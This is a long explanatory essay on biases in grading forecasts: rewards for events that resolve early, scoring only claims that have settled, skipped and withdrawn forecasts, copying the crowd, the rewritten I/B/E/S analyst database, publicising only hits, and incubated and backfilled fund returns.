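The sample had 215,581 forecasts from 202 forecasters, each of whom had answered at least 40 questions of each kind. Hoga and Lehmann compared each person's calibration on the two kinds, so that differences between the people attracted to each kind would not matter. They also reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics, because 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions were about elections, compared with 3% on the others.

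Forecasters were well calibrated on fixed-date questions, but their forecasts were too high on questions that could come true early. On the latter, the average forecast was about 36% for events that happened 30% of the time and about 79% for events that happened 70% of the time. On fixed-date questions, the averages were 33% and 70%. The results were similar when Hoga and Lehmann used only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last. Poor calibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on questions that could come true early and 0.002 on fixed-date questions.

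The data can't directly show that impatience is the cause, since people might simply overrate the chances of wars, resignations and new products. Hoga and Lehmann's main argument against such a bias is that the error seems to reverse on questions that can fail early but come true only at the end, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on the 197 such questions they had set aside tended to be too low, as their theory predicts, although the pattern was less clear and most of the questions were about competitions.

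This rules out a general tendency to say yes, but not a tendency to expect dramatic change too soon. A World Cup team's elimination is also an event, so people who overestimate the chance of events would underestimate the team's chance of surviving to win.

The size of the effect is another reason to doubt the impatience explanation. According to the formula, an honest 70% becomes 79% only if forecasters value the score they get when an event happens at least 60% more than the score they would get at the deadline. The median forecast in the data covered only 118 days, and ordinary impatience over a few months is much weaker than that. Hoga and Lehmann think a preference for honesty keeps forecasters from exaggerating as much as would benefit them, but then their impatience would have to be even stronger to produce the same overstatement. The overstatement is well supported, but impatience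 is probably only part of the explanation.

Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies:

- Graders could increase rewards over time to offset impatience. This requires knowing how impatient each forecaster is, and it makes the payoffs harder to understand.
- They could ask about a fixed date and withhold the reward until then, for example by asking whether China will have invaded Taiwan on 1 January. Hoga and Lehmann prefer this option because it is simple. But if the date is far away, forecasters may not care about the result, and a few fixed dates provide less information than a full forecast of the timing. It also can't stop informal rewards, since a pundit whose prediction comes true early gets the admiration immediately.
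- They could stop scoring and rewarding forecasts. This removes the incentive to be accurate as well, and it would be hard to eliminate reputation, which was enough to produce the effect on Metaculus.
- They could correct the forecasts afterwards. This requires knowing how much forecasters exaggerate, and Hoga and Lehmann don't expect their estimate to apply in other settings.

### Grading only the claims that have settled

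Scoring claims as they settle can introduce a bias even if every forecast is honest. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and three of the events happen every year. A reckless rival gives every event a 90% chance.

| Grading date | Claims settled | Events that happened | Forecaster's mean Brier score | Rival's mean Brier score |
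|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 3 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After 5 years | 15 | 15 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After 10 years | 100 | 30 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

For nearly ten years, every settled claim has come true, so the rival looks almost perfect. The 70 events that never happen count against the rival only at the end. A claim with no deadline is worse, because it can never settle as false. Anyone who grades predictions about AI milestones as the milestones arrive will have this problem.

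Hoga and Lehmann call this "surprisingly early bias". To avoid it, they used only questions whose scheduled end had passed by August 2024, when they collected the data, and so excluded 35 questions. They also did not sort forecasts by how long the events took to happen, because the group with short waits would contain more events that happened sooner than expected, and even a perfect forecaster would look miscalibrated in that group.

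Waiting for every deadline before grading forecasts is safe but slow. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) provides a way to grade earlier. "Right-censoring" means that the grader knows only that an event had not happened by a certain time. The three researchers work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which has to grade forecasts of when a river will flood, even if no flood happens.

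In one simulation, 10,000 products each fail after a number of months that is the sum of three random parts. The best forecaster knows the first two parts and the true distribution of the third. A pessimist has the same information but expects the third part to take half as long. If the grader scores only the products that have failed within four months, about 21% of them, the pessimist has a lower average error than the best forecaster, 0.237 against 0.315. Once every product has failed, the best forecaster has the lower average error, 0.495 against 0.576.

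### Scoring up to a fixed horizon

The error in that experiment is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to forecasts of when something will happen. At each moment, it takes the Brier score for the question "has the event happened yet?", and it adds these up over time. Taggart and colleagues recommend stopping the sum at a horizon that is the same for every forecast. If F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, the score is

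the integral from 0 to the horizon of (F(s) − 1)² once the event has happened and F(s)² before then

Events that haven't happened stay in the sample, and the grader scores them as "not yet" up to the horizon. With a six-month horizon, the best forecaster in the simulation beats the pessimist by 0.232 to 0.275.

The same method works for the 100 claims. Suppose the forecaster and the rival both spread their probabilities evenly over the ten years, so that by the end of year five the forecaster has given each event a 15% chance of having happened and the rival 45%. Their Brier scores at the end of each of the first five years add up to 0.40 for the forecaster and 0.60 for the rival, so the reckless rival is already behind five years before the deadline.

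Keeping the unfinished cases in the sample is not enough. Survival-CRPS, an existing score for medical and similar data, includes them, but it scores the whole forecast when the event has happened and only the part before the horizon when it hasn't. The outcome therefore determines how much of the forecast counts, as in Sempere and Lawsen's example. In the simulation, this score also ranks the pessimist first.

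Fixed horizons can be used for events that may never happen, and they require forecasts only up to the horizon. Taggart and colleagues used one to compare two flood forecasting systems in the Nepean–Hawkesbury river catchment. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions when the systems issued forecasts, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days the forecasts covered, so scoring only the floods would have discarded most of the forecasts.

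The choice of horizon can change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expects failures too late beats a less informed, unbiased one at six months (0.380 against 0.440) but loses at twelve (0.943 against 0.920). A grader should therefore choose the horizon before seeing the results, or report several.

Taggart and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can properly grade a forecast of the average time until an event, because two forecasts can agree on every year before the horizon and still have different averages if they differ about later years. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem. A forecaster who wants an early grade should therefore publish the probability that the event will happen by each of several dates, or at least a median date. A grader can use medians to tell forecasters apart only if some of those medians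 fall before the horizon.

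## Skipped, withdrawn and deleted forecasts

A scorer can grade only the forecasts in the record. Others are missing because the forecaster skipped the question, withdrew from it partway through, or deleted the forecast afterwards. The harm depends largely on what the forecaster knew at the time. Someone who skips a question knows only how hard it looks, while someone who withdraws has seen some of the news. Someone who deletes a forecast may already know it was wrong.

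### Skipping uncertain questions

A forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip uncertain questions, even if they know the exact probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen prove this as follows. Suppose the forecaster has averaged 0.09 so far and knows that the true probability for a new question is q. Reporting q honestly gives the lowest expected score, q(1 − q), which is 0.09 when q is 10% or 90% and higher in between, reaching 0.25 at 50%. Answering a question in that range therefore raises the forecaster's expected average, while skipping it leaves the average at 0.09. A forecast between 30% and 70% raises the average whatever happens, because a 30% forecast scores 0.09 at best, when the event doesn't happen, and anything closer to 50% always scores higher than 0.09.

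Skipping questions also gives a forecaster more reason to skip others. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every question, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Answering everything gives an average score of 0.167. Questions between 21% and 79% have a worse expected score than that, so the forecaster drops them and averages 0.091 on the rest. Questions between about 10% and 90% have a worse expected score than this new average.

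| Questions the forecaster answers | Share of questions | Expected average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 0.167 |
| Below 21% or above 79% | 42% | 0.091 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 20% | 0.047 |

A much weaker forecaster, who is always 10 percentage points off and answers only the easiest fifth of the questions, would have an expected score of 0.057. This person would rank far ahead of the perfect forecaster who answered every question on a leaderboard of raw averages.

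People also skip questions for innocent reasons, such as lacking time or knowing nothing about the subject. Tetlock advises forecasters to focus on questions where hard work is likely to help, which is sensible for an individual. Sempere and Lawsen reply that people who need answers to particular questions shouldn't reward skill at finding easier ones. A scorer can reasonably let a specialist in Asian politics skip questions about football, but it is a problem if the specialist answers only the easy questions about Asian politics.

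### Scoring against the crowd

Subtracting other people's scores on the same question removes most of the advantage of choosing easy questions, because other people do well on them too. Metaculus's Peer score and Good Judgment Open's relative Brier score both do this.

If the site then averages the differences, forecasters still have a reason to skip questions on which they expect to beat the crowd by less than usual, because answering them would hurt their average. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event won't happen. A perfect forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters typically beat the crowd by at least ten times as much, so this forecaster protects their average by keeping quiet, and the crowd never gets the information. However, this selectivity may steer people towards the questions where they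 have the most to add.

A score relative to other forecasters also depends on how skilled they are. A forecaster can look excellent by answering questions that attract only beginners. Sempere and Lawsen describe a dishonest version, in which someone opens fake accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the same questions. This works best on questions that few other people answer.

### Why sums reward copying

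Adding up the differences instead of averaging them removes the incentive to skip. Good Judgment Open adds up relative Brier scores within each tournament and scores skipped questions as 0, so users benefit from answering even when they expect only a small gain. Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores and also counts skipped questions as 0. It divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum, which rewards people for answering every question.

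The problem with sums is that they reward people for copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, if the site subtracts the average of everyone's scores, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question does better by submitting the crowd's average forecast than by skipping. The reason is that the Brier score is a squared error. For any group of forecasts, the average score is worse than the score of the average forecast by exactly the variance of the forecasts:

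average score − score of the average forecast = variance of the forecasts

Suppose five people forecast 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and a copier submits their average, 40%. If the event happens, the five have an average Brier score of 0.38 and the copier scores 0.36, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.18 and the copier scores 0.16. The copier's lead is 0.02 either way, which equals the variance of the five forecasts. Over 200 such questions, that lead adds up to 4.0. A specialist who beats the average score by 0.06 on 40 questions, three times the copier's margin, builds up a lead of only 2.4.

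Sempere and Lawsen thought that, under an older Metaculus points system, someone who just copied the community's median forecast could reach the top 100 within a few months of signing up. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had been less accurate per question than the community. Metaculus stopped using those points as its main score in late 2023, but a copier can still do well on its newer Baseline Accuracy ranking. According to *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard*, that ranking is a sum and recognizes people who answer many questions, while the Peer Accuracy ranking uses an average and recognizes people who research a few questions deeply.

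Copying also makes the crowd's forecast worse. People who copy the crowd to pick up a few points rarely come back to update, so their old forecasts hold back the average when new information arrives. Copying does less damage if beginners adjust the crowd's number a little using their own judgment, since the adjustments may improve the crowd's forecast.

Hiding the crowd's forecast at first, as Metaculus often does in tournaments, makes copying harder. A site can also subtract the score of the crowd's combined forecast, so that copying it scores zero. Good Judgment Open does nearly this by subtracting the median of its users' Brier scores. On a yes-or-no question, the median forecast gets the median score, so anyone who copies that forecast gets 0, the same as for skipping. But the consensus the site displays is the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, and copying it could still beat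 skipping if recent forecasters know more.

Metaculus's old tournament score also compared each forecaster with the median of the others. Because a crowd's combined forecast is better than most of its members' forecasts, most people who answer honestly would end up with negative totals and would have scored higher by not taking part. A site has to choose between rewarding people who copy the crowd and discouraging ordinary forecasters.

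Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring everyone to answer every question, or scoring people as if they had submitted the community median until they make their own forecast. A forecaster who skips a hard question then gets the crowd's score on it, and people who notice that the crowd is wrong give up a better score by staying silent. But this doesn't reward whoever forecasts first, and it suits a tournament of 50 questions much better than a site with thousands, where most of each person's record would consist of other people's forecasts.

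### Adjusting for difficulty

When people have answered different questions, a scorer can try to estimate how hard each question was. A simple model treats every score as a sum:

score = forecaster's usual error + difficulty of the question + luck

The scorer estimates all the errors and difficulties together, using forecasters who answered more than one set of questions to link the sets. Suppose four forecasters answer three question sets of equal size and get the following average Brier scores.

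| Forecaster | Hard set | Easy set | Medium set | Raw average | Average gap to the other person | Adjusted gap to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | – | – | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0.08 | – | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Cleo | – | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 | +0.075 | +0.10 |
| Dev | – | – | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Dev has the best raw average and the best score against other people, because the only other person on the medium set was Cleo. But Cleo was 0.10 worse than Ben on the easy set, so beating her by 0.05 puts Dev 0.05 behind Ben. Ana, who had the worst raw average, comes out best.

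The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every kind of question. If Cleo is good at medium questions and careless with easy ones, the calculation is unfair to Dev. Each link in the chain also adds random error, so the comparison between Ana and Dev is much less certain than the one between Ana and Ben. If nobody had answered both the easy and medium sets, the scorer could not compare Ana with Dev.

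### Withdrawing a forecast

Good Judgment Open doesn't let users withdraw from a question or delete a forecast. They can only replace it with a new one. The site says it wants to stop people from withdrawing or deleting forecasts "when it becomes clear that they will receive a bad score".

Metaculus lets users withdraw a forecast at any time while a question is open. According to *The State of Metaculus*, the option is for people who don't want to be "on the hook" to update their forecasts. Metaculus says that after withdrawing, a user scores 0 and builds up no coverage, and the forecast stops counting towards the Community Prediction. The user keeps the scores and coverage from before the withdrawal, good or bad, and past values of the Community Prediction don't change. A cross on the question's timeline marks the withdrawal.

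In Metaculus's example, a forecaster called Bailey predicts 60% for the first three days of a five-day question and then withdraws. The question resolves Yes, and Bailey earns 5 Baseline points a day, or 15 in total, instead of the 25 for keeping the forecast all five days. If the question had resolved No, withdrawing would have reduced Bailey's loss from 32 points to about 19.

A forecaster who still has an opinion does better to update a forecast than to withdraw it to escape a bad score. For example, if someone has forecast 90%, hears bad news, and now thinks the probability is 10%, leaving the old forecast in place for the rest of the question has an expected Baseline score of about −200. Withdrawing scores 0, and changing the forecast to 10% has an expected score of +53. An honest forecast never has a negative expected Baseline score, because the baseline is a forecast of 50%. On the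 Peer score, however, someone who knows less than everyone else may expect to lose points by continuing to forecast.

So the abuse that worries Good Judgment Open depends mainly on whether withdrawing also cancels the score for earlier days. If it does, withdrawal is as bad as deletion. Withdrawal can also be abused if a scorer grades only the forecasts still standing on the last day. A forecaster could wait until the day before, withdraw from every question that was still uncertain, and keep those whose answers had become obvious. This is like skipping the uncertain questions, except that the forecaster has months of extra news when choosing which to drop.

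There is a good case for allowing withdrawal. A forecast that someone made in January and then forgot may no longer match what they believe in December. Scoring it every day measures diligence more than skill at judging probabilities, and including it in the crowd's forecast makes that forecast worse. Someone who falls ill or changes jobs shouldn't have to choose between checking 80 questions a week and damaging their record. People may also make more forecasts if they know they can withdraw later.

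The argument against letting forecasters withdraw is that they don't stop at random. They are more likely to lose interest in a question when it has become difficult or the news is going against them, so the days they skip are the ones that would have tested them. Readers may also have relied on the forecast. A pundit who has spent ten months telling the public that a recession is coming should not be able to drop the subject in the eleventh.

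Metaculus's rule deals with most of these objections because it keeps a forecaster's scores from the days before they withdrew and shows when they withdrew. Readers should consider coverage alongside the score, because a good average from someone who routinely withdraws halfway through a question is weaker evidence than the same average from someone who stays to the end.

Good Judgment Open's ban also has a gap, because users can delete their entire accounts. Someone with eight accounts could use each one to enter a different combination of Yes and No on three questions, then delete the seven with at least one wrong answer and keep the one with a perfect record.

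### The database that kept changing

The best-documented case of a changing record is I/B/E/S, a database of stock analysts' recommendations and forecasts that Thomson Financial ran in the 2000s. Each recommendation is coded from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). Academics used the database to study whether analysts have any skill, and The Wall Street Journal used it to pick its annual list of the best analysts.

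Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, compared seven copies of the recommendations database downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Every copy went back to October 1993, so the older records should have been identical. When comparing two copies, they matched records by brokerage firm, company and date within the period both covered.

| Downloads compared | Records in the earlier one | Share that differed | Most common change |
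|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 222,694 | 10.8% | About 13,000 deletions |
| 2001 and 2002 | 266,619 | 8.4% | About 13,300 deletions |
| 2002 and 2003 | 280,567 | 13.1% | About 18,500 additions |
| 2003 and 2004 | 332,145 | 17.4% | About 33,300 additions |
| 2004 and 2005 | 450,225 | 21.7% | About 92,200 deletions |
| 2005 and 2007 | 414,881 | 1.6% | About 4,500 deletions |

Across all the comparisons, Ljungqvist and colleagues counted 131,413 deletions, 74,214 additions and 15,828 altered recommendations, such as a "buy" that had become a "hold". In another 23,838 cases the recommendation was still there but the analyst's name was missing, which is as bad as a deletion for anyone judging that analyst.

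The changes disproportionately affected bold recommendations, those at least one step away from the average of other analysts. These made up 30% of the 2002 download but 37% of the records in it that later needed correcting. The recommendations deleted between 2002 and 2003 had an average rating of 1.63, between "strong buy" and "buy", while the added ones averaged 2.45. The edited history made analysts look more cautious than they had been, at a time when the stock market had crashed and regulators were investigating Wall Street for promoting bad shares.

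### A withdrawn draft and an explanation

The researchers' first draft, from August 2006, was about the missing analyst names. Its summary, reproduced in *Revisionist revisions at IBES* (2006), reports nearly 20,000 removals between the 2002 and 2004 downloads. Shares whose "buy" recommendation later lost its analyst's name had underperformed other recommended shares by up to 11% a year. The researchers suggested that the most embarrassing recommendations were the most likely to lose their names. They also found that analysts whose records improved through these removals had better careers afterwards than their ability would predict.

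Thomson replied that the researchers had used incomplete data and that the names were available in other files. The researchers withdrew the draft after the company gave them new information, as WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data* reported. In a broader version from February 2007, they reported 54,729 changes among 280,463 records. *Analyst Back Dating Scandal* (Ritholtz, 2007) quotes their finding that at one brokerage firm, 91.5% of the 234 added records were "sell" recommendations, which multiplied the firm's number of "sells" by 20. In a comment below the article, Thomson's media director called the claims "baseless" and denied any systematic changes to the firms' data.

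Some people suspected the analysts. According to *Are Some Stock Analysts Rewriting History?* (2007), analysts could look up their own records on a Thomson website and ask for corrections. Thomson said its staff reviewed each request carefully, but a former executive doubted it. Brad Barber, a finance professor, thought giving analysts any say in the data could "only lead to bias". The researchers did not accuse anyone of misconduct.

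In May 2007 Thomson began telling some clients, in confidence, that it had accidentally added, dropped or altered tens of thousands of recommendations. Ljungqvist and colleagues summarize the company's explanation in an appendix to a 2008 draft:

- Most deletions and additions came from a table that translated each firm's wording into the five-point scale. If a firm changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might overwrite the old entry, and every past "market perform" from that firm would disappear from the next copy. In September 2001, one firm lost all 1,716 of these records, and they came back in November 2002 when Thomson noticed that thousands of recommendations were missing.
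- Thomson had also included recommendations from eight quantitative research groups by mistake, and later removed them. This and the translation errors account for most of the additions and deletions between 2003 and 2005.
- The names disappeared during a clean-up in 2003 of the table showing which analyst covered which company.
- Most altered ratings came from brokerage firms. When a firm adopted a new scale, it sometimes asked Thomson to convert its entire history to match. Thomson estimated that about 20% of the alterations between 2002 and 2004 were its own mistakes in carrying out these requests.

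The explanation is plausible because it accounts for errors that are systematic but not deliberate. Losing every "market perform" from one firm changes that firm's average rating, even if the clerk didn't know what the recommendations were. The errors also didn't consistently make analysts look better. The altered records were too optimistic in the first three downloads and too pessimistic in the last three, compared with a corrected 2007 copy. Shares that analysts had upgraded rose by an average of 2.30% over three days on the 2004 copy but 3.02% on the corrected copy, so the faulty record made that advice look worse than it was.

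This is still Thomson's own account, and it leaves room for bias. Converting old ratings to a new scale deliberately changes the record, even if the motive is innocent, so it no longer matches what investors read at the time. Thomson also permanently deleted some records because brokerage firms no longer wanted their data in the database, although it told its clients when it did so. The 2008 draft no longer includes the claim that missing names helped analysts' careers.

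The errors affected measured skill. Ljungqvist and colleagues ran a standard test on each copy. Every six months, they ranked analysts by how well their recommended shares had done over a five-day window compared with similar shares, then checked whether the top fifth stayed ahead of the bottom fifth over the next six months. It did on every copy, so the basic finding that some analysts are better than others still holds. But compared with the corrected copy, the 2002 download overstated the gap by about 20% and the 2001 download by 15%, errors that someone using only one download could not have noticed.

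Thomson planned to release a version showing the recommendations as the firms had originally made them. Researchers later found other kinds of problems with the database. Bradley and colleagues (2016) found that it gave later times than newswires did for recommendations released during trading hours, so analysts who may have been ahead of the news seemed to be following it. Law (2023), in *Stressed by IBES anonymization?*, reports that in 2017, earlier than I/B/E/S had disclosed, the database began omitting the names of analysts behind forecasts for companies outside the US. Law could recover some of the names by checking the forecasts against the recommendations data, where most names remained.

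### Comparing copies

Ljungqvist and colleagues could find the changes only because they had kept old copies. The same method works for any record of forecasts. A scorer saves the whole record at regular intervals, matches the entries by forecaster, question and date, and lists any changes.

The scorer can then check whether the missing forecasts were unusually bad. Suppose a forecaster deleted ten forecasts of 70%, and eight turned out to be wrong. If the forecaster is calibrated and deletes forecasts for reasons unrelated to the outcome, about three should be wrong, and the chance of eight or more is about one in 600.

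Periodic copies miss any forecast that is posted and deleted between them. A forecast that stays up for one week has about a one in four chance of appearing in a monthly copy. More frequent copies help, and logs that reveal every deletion would solve the problem. For forecasts on social media or personal blogs, where the author controls the record, someone else has to keep the copy. Metaculus has pages that preserve public figures' predictions with their sources and dates. But these pages depend on readers to report the predictions, so they are likely to contain the memorable ones and don't show how many others there were.

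If the scorer has a copy of a deleted forecast, the simplest policy is to score it as if it were still standing. Some deletions correct honest mistakes, such as typing 9% instead of 90%, but a forecaster can also correct these by submitting a new forecast straight away. Under a time-averaged score, the wrong number then counts for only a few minutes.

### Calculating the worst case

Sometimes a scorer knows that forecasts are missing but not what they were. The Brier score still allows a range, because every forecast scores between 0 and 1. If a record has n visible forecasts with an average score of s, and m forecasts are missing, the true average lies between

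ns / (n + m) and (ns + m) / (n + m)

Suppose a forecaster has 40 visible forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.12 and is known to have deleted ten others. The visible scores add up to 4.8. If all ten deleted forecasts were perfect, the true average is 4.8 / 50 = 0.096. If all ten were as wrong as possible, it is 14.8 / 50 = 0.296, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With only six deletions, the worst case would be 0.235, so the forecaster would still have done better than 0.25.

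The worst case is usually far-fetched, so it helps to ask how bad the deleted forecasts would have to be to change the conclusion. The ten would have to average 0.77 to raise this forecaster's average to 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. A forecaster scores 0.77 by giving 88% to something that doesn't happen, and ten such misses are possible if the forecaster deletes only their worst forecasts. If the ten were instead 70% forecasts of things that didn't happen, the true average would be 0.194, which is much worse than the visible 0.12 but still better than 0.25.

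Partial information about the missing forecasts can narrow the range. If the scorer knows that all ten were 70% but not which questions they were about, each one scored either 0.09 or 0.49, and the true average lies between 0.114 and 0.194. Knowing the questions and their outcomes, but not the probabilities, doesn't narrow the range, because the forecaster could have given any probability.

The log score is much less suitable for this purpose, because a single deleted forecast of 0% could make the average minus infinity. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so the lowest possible score for a forecast there is −6.9, but ten such scores among 50 forecasts would still lower the average by about 1.4.

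On the Brier scale, the width of the range of possible average scores equals the share of forecasts that are missing, so ten missing out of 50 give a range of 0.2. With even 2% missing, the range is 0.02, as large as the gap that MacKay treats as good evidence of a difference in skill over 100 questions. A scorer who doesn't know how many forecasts are missing can't calculate a useful range.

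## Publicizing only the forecasts that came true

A complete record can still mislead people who see only its best parts. Forecasters sometimes advertise their hits and keep quiet about their misses. Sometimes a promoter runs many forecasters, funds or versions of an AI system and publicizes only the one that did best. The public can also do the selecting itself, by remembering whoever predicted a surprise and forgetting everyone else.

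### Counting the guesses

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* describes a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, adds that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit after every sell-off. The post argues that a real track record needs enough scorable forecasts, registered in advance, to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

The number of correct forecasts means little without the number attempted. Someone who predicts ten yes-or-no events by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. With 20 events, the same person has a 59% chance of getting at least ten right, and with 30 events, a 98% chance. If the person mentions only ten correct forecasts, an audience can't tell these cases apart.

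A promoter can produce an impressive record by recruiting many forecasters, rather than having one make many predictions, and publicizing only the best. If 1,024 people each predict ten yes-or-no events by coin flip, one perfect record is expected, and there is a 63% chance of at least one. If 100 people each make 20 such guesses, about two will get 15 or more right. Someone shown only one of those two records would see at least 75% accuracy, which a guesser has only a 2% chance of reaching, and might reasonably conclude that the forecaster had skill.

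### What a perfect record proves

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much evidence a perfect record provides. The odds in favour of a claim after you see some evidence are the old odds multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a promoter sells forecasts of yes-or-no events. Either the promoter's method works and each forecast has an 80% chance of being right, or it is worthless and each has a 50% chance. You think there is a 1% chance that it works. The promoter then shows you ten forecasts that all came true. If the promoter made N separate sets of ten, the chance that at least one set is perfect is 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)ᴺ if the method works and 1 − (1 − 0.5¹⁰)ᴺ if it doesn't.

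| Sets of ten the promoter made | Chance of a perfect set if the method works | Chance if it is worthless | Ratio | Your new probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.1% | 110 | 53% |
| 10 | 68% | 1% | 70 | 41% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 9% | 11 | 10% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

If there was only one set of forecasts, a perfect record raises your probability from 1% to 53%. If there were 10,000 sets, you learn nothing from it, because the promoter would have had a perfect set to show you either way.

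You usually don't know how many sets there were, and even a slight suspicion that there were many removes most of the evidence's value. If you think there is a 10% chance the promoter made 1,024 sets and a 90% chance there was only one, the ratio falls from 110 to about 3, and your probability rises only from 1% to 3%.

### The Baltimore stockbroker

RealClearMarkets' *Pundits, Coin Tosses & Typing Monkeys* (2011) tells a well-known story about a struggling stockbroker who buys a mailing list of 10,000 people. He sends half of them a newsletter advising them to buy a certain stock and the other half one advising them to bet against it. A month later, he drops the 5,000 who got the wrong advice, splits the rest in two, and does the same with another stock. After four months, 625 people have seen four correct predictions in a row, and the broker asks them to hand over their savings.

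Any one person on the list had a one in 16 chance of receiving four correct letters, the same as if the broker had been honestly guessing, so the letters are weak evidence of skill. Someone who began by thinking that one broker in 100 can call stocks with 80% accuracy should now put the chance that this broker can at about 6%. The scheme guarantees that 625 people see a perfect record, and only they hear the sales pitch. If the broker later published their testimonials, those would not be evidence of skill, because the scheme always produces 625 people who have seen a perfect record.

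In *Betting On Math*, the mathematician Ellenberg found no evidence that anyone had ever actually run the scheme. A commenter in *Is this famous investment scam real or fiction?* (2012) traces the idea back at least to a 1957 episode of the TV series Alfred Hitchcock Presents. The closest real case Ellenberg found was a 2008 television show by the British magician Derren Brown. According to the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *How Not to Be Wrong*, Brown sent a woman correct tips for five horse races in a row and persuaded her to bet her life savings on a sixth. He then revealed he had sent the other possible combinations to thousands of other people.

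Every tip the woman received was real, which distinguishes selection from fabrication. CBS News' *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing* (2026) reports that a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation found that the prediction market Polymarket had paid people to make videos of fake trades with large winnings. Some users of a popular betting site will have had large real wins, and videos of those alone could have misled viewers almost as much.

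### Funds that start in private

Ellenberg compares the stockbroker's trick to incubation, a legal way of launching mutual funds. A company starts several funds with its own money, runs them privately for a few years, and opens some of them to the public. The funds it closes often disappear without public notice.

Suppose a company incubates twelve funds whose managers have no skill, and the funds' annual returns relative to the market have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best of the twelve will beat the market by about 16 points. Doubling the standard deviation doubles this to about 33 points, so the company has a reason to let incubated funds take more risk. The Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes one firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which showed a return of 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that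 fund, and its later performance was mediocre.

In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) studied the industry from 1996 to 2005, when companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds. Incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk and attracted more money once they opened, but their performance advantage then disappeared. Including the private years made the average fund's risk-adjusted return look 0.84 percentage points better than it was. Evans could study these funds only because companies that want to advertise a fund's past returns have to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

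Luck may not explain the whole reversal. *Star Creation* reports that some companies subsidize their incubated funds and stop after selling them to the public, which would lower returns even if the managers had real skill. Companies also don't always choose the winners. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that the average incubated fund had an advantage of up to 3.41% a year, but that many of the released funds had done badly in private. Companies tended to launch these anyway when they were of a type that attracts a lot of money. So the released funds are a biased sample, but less biased than if companies released only their best fund.

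### Histories that arrive late

Hedge funds are private investment funds that don't have to publish their results, but many report to commercial databases, mainly to attract investors. A fund can wait until it has done well before joining a database, then supply its earlier returns, which researchers call backfill.

Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, used the date each fund joined the TASS and HFR databases to identify backfilled returns, which made up about 40% of all returns in the two databases. The median fund joined with 16 months of past returns, and about a tenth had more than six years. Researchers had usually dealt with backfilling by dropping each fund's first 12 or 24 months.

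| Returns counted in TASS | Average return per year |
|---|---|
| All of them | 10.16% |
| All except each fund's first 12 months | 9.11% |
| All except each fund's first 24 months | 8.82% |
| All except each fund's first 36 months | 8.76% |
| Only those after the fund joined | 5.66% |

The usual correction removed less than a third of the bias because it left in most of the backfilled returns of the funds with the longest histories. In HFR, counting only the returns from after each fund joined lowered the average return by about 3.5 percentage points.

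Backfill also makes past returns look better over time, even if nobody changes an existing entry. In a 2006 copy of TASS, only 6% of the returns for 2005 were backfilled. Ten years later the figure was 41%, because funds that joined in the meantime had added their earlier returns.

Selection can also create false patterns. With all returns included, small hedge funds in TASS seemed to beat large ones by 0.77 percentage points a quarter, and the youngest seemed to beat the oldest by 1.08. Both differences largely vanished once Jorion and Schwarz removed the backfill, probably because funds are small and young in the years before they join, and the returns from those years are biased upward. Even without the backfill, there was one sign of skill, as the funds with the best recent returns beat those with the worst by 1.83 points over the next quarter.

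The opposite problem, survivorship bias, arises when a database drops funds that close. Jorion and Schwarz cite an estimate that surviving funds outperformed dead ones by 8.4% a year. Most databases have kept their dead funds since 1994, but the bias can return unnoticed. *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns* (Aggarwal and Jorion, 2010) found that about 60% of the funds TASS added between April 1999 and November 2001, after it merged with another database, were probably included only because they had survived until the merger. This inflated returns by more than 5% a year.

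Joenväärä, Kauppila and colleagues (2019), in *Hedge Fund Performance*, combined seven hedge fund databases and found that the average return in single databases was 0.58 to 1.25 percentage points a year higher than in the combined one. Funds that reported to more databases had higher average returns. Anyone who judged forecasters from a single public list that the forecasters had chosen to join would face a similar problem.

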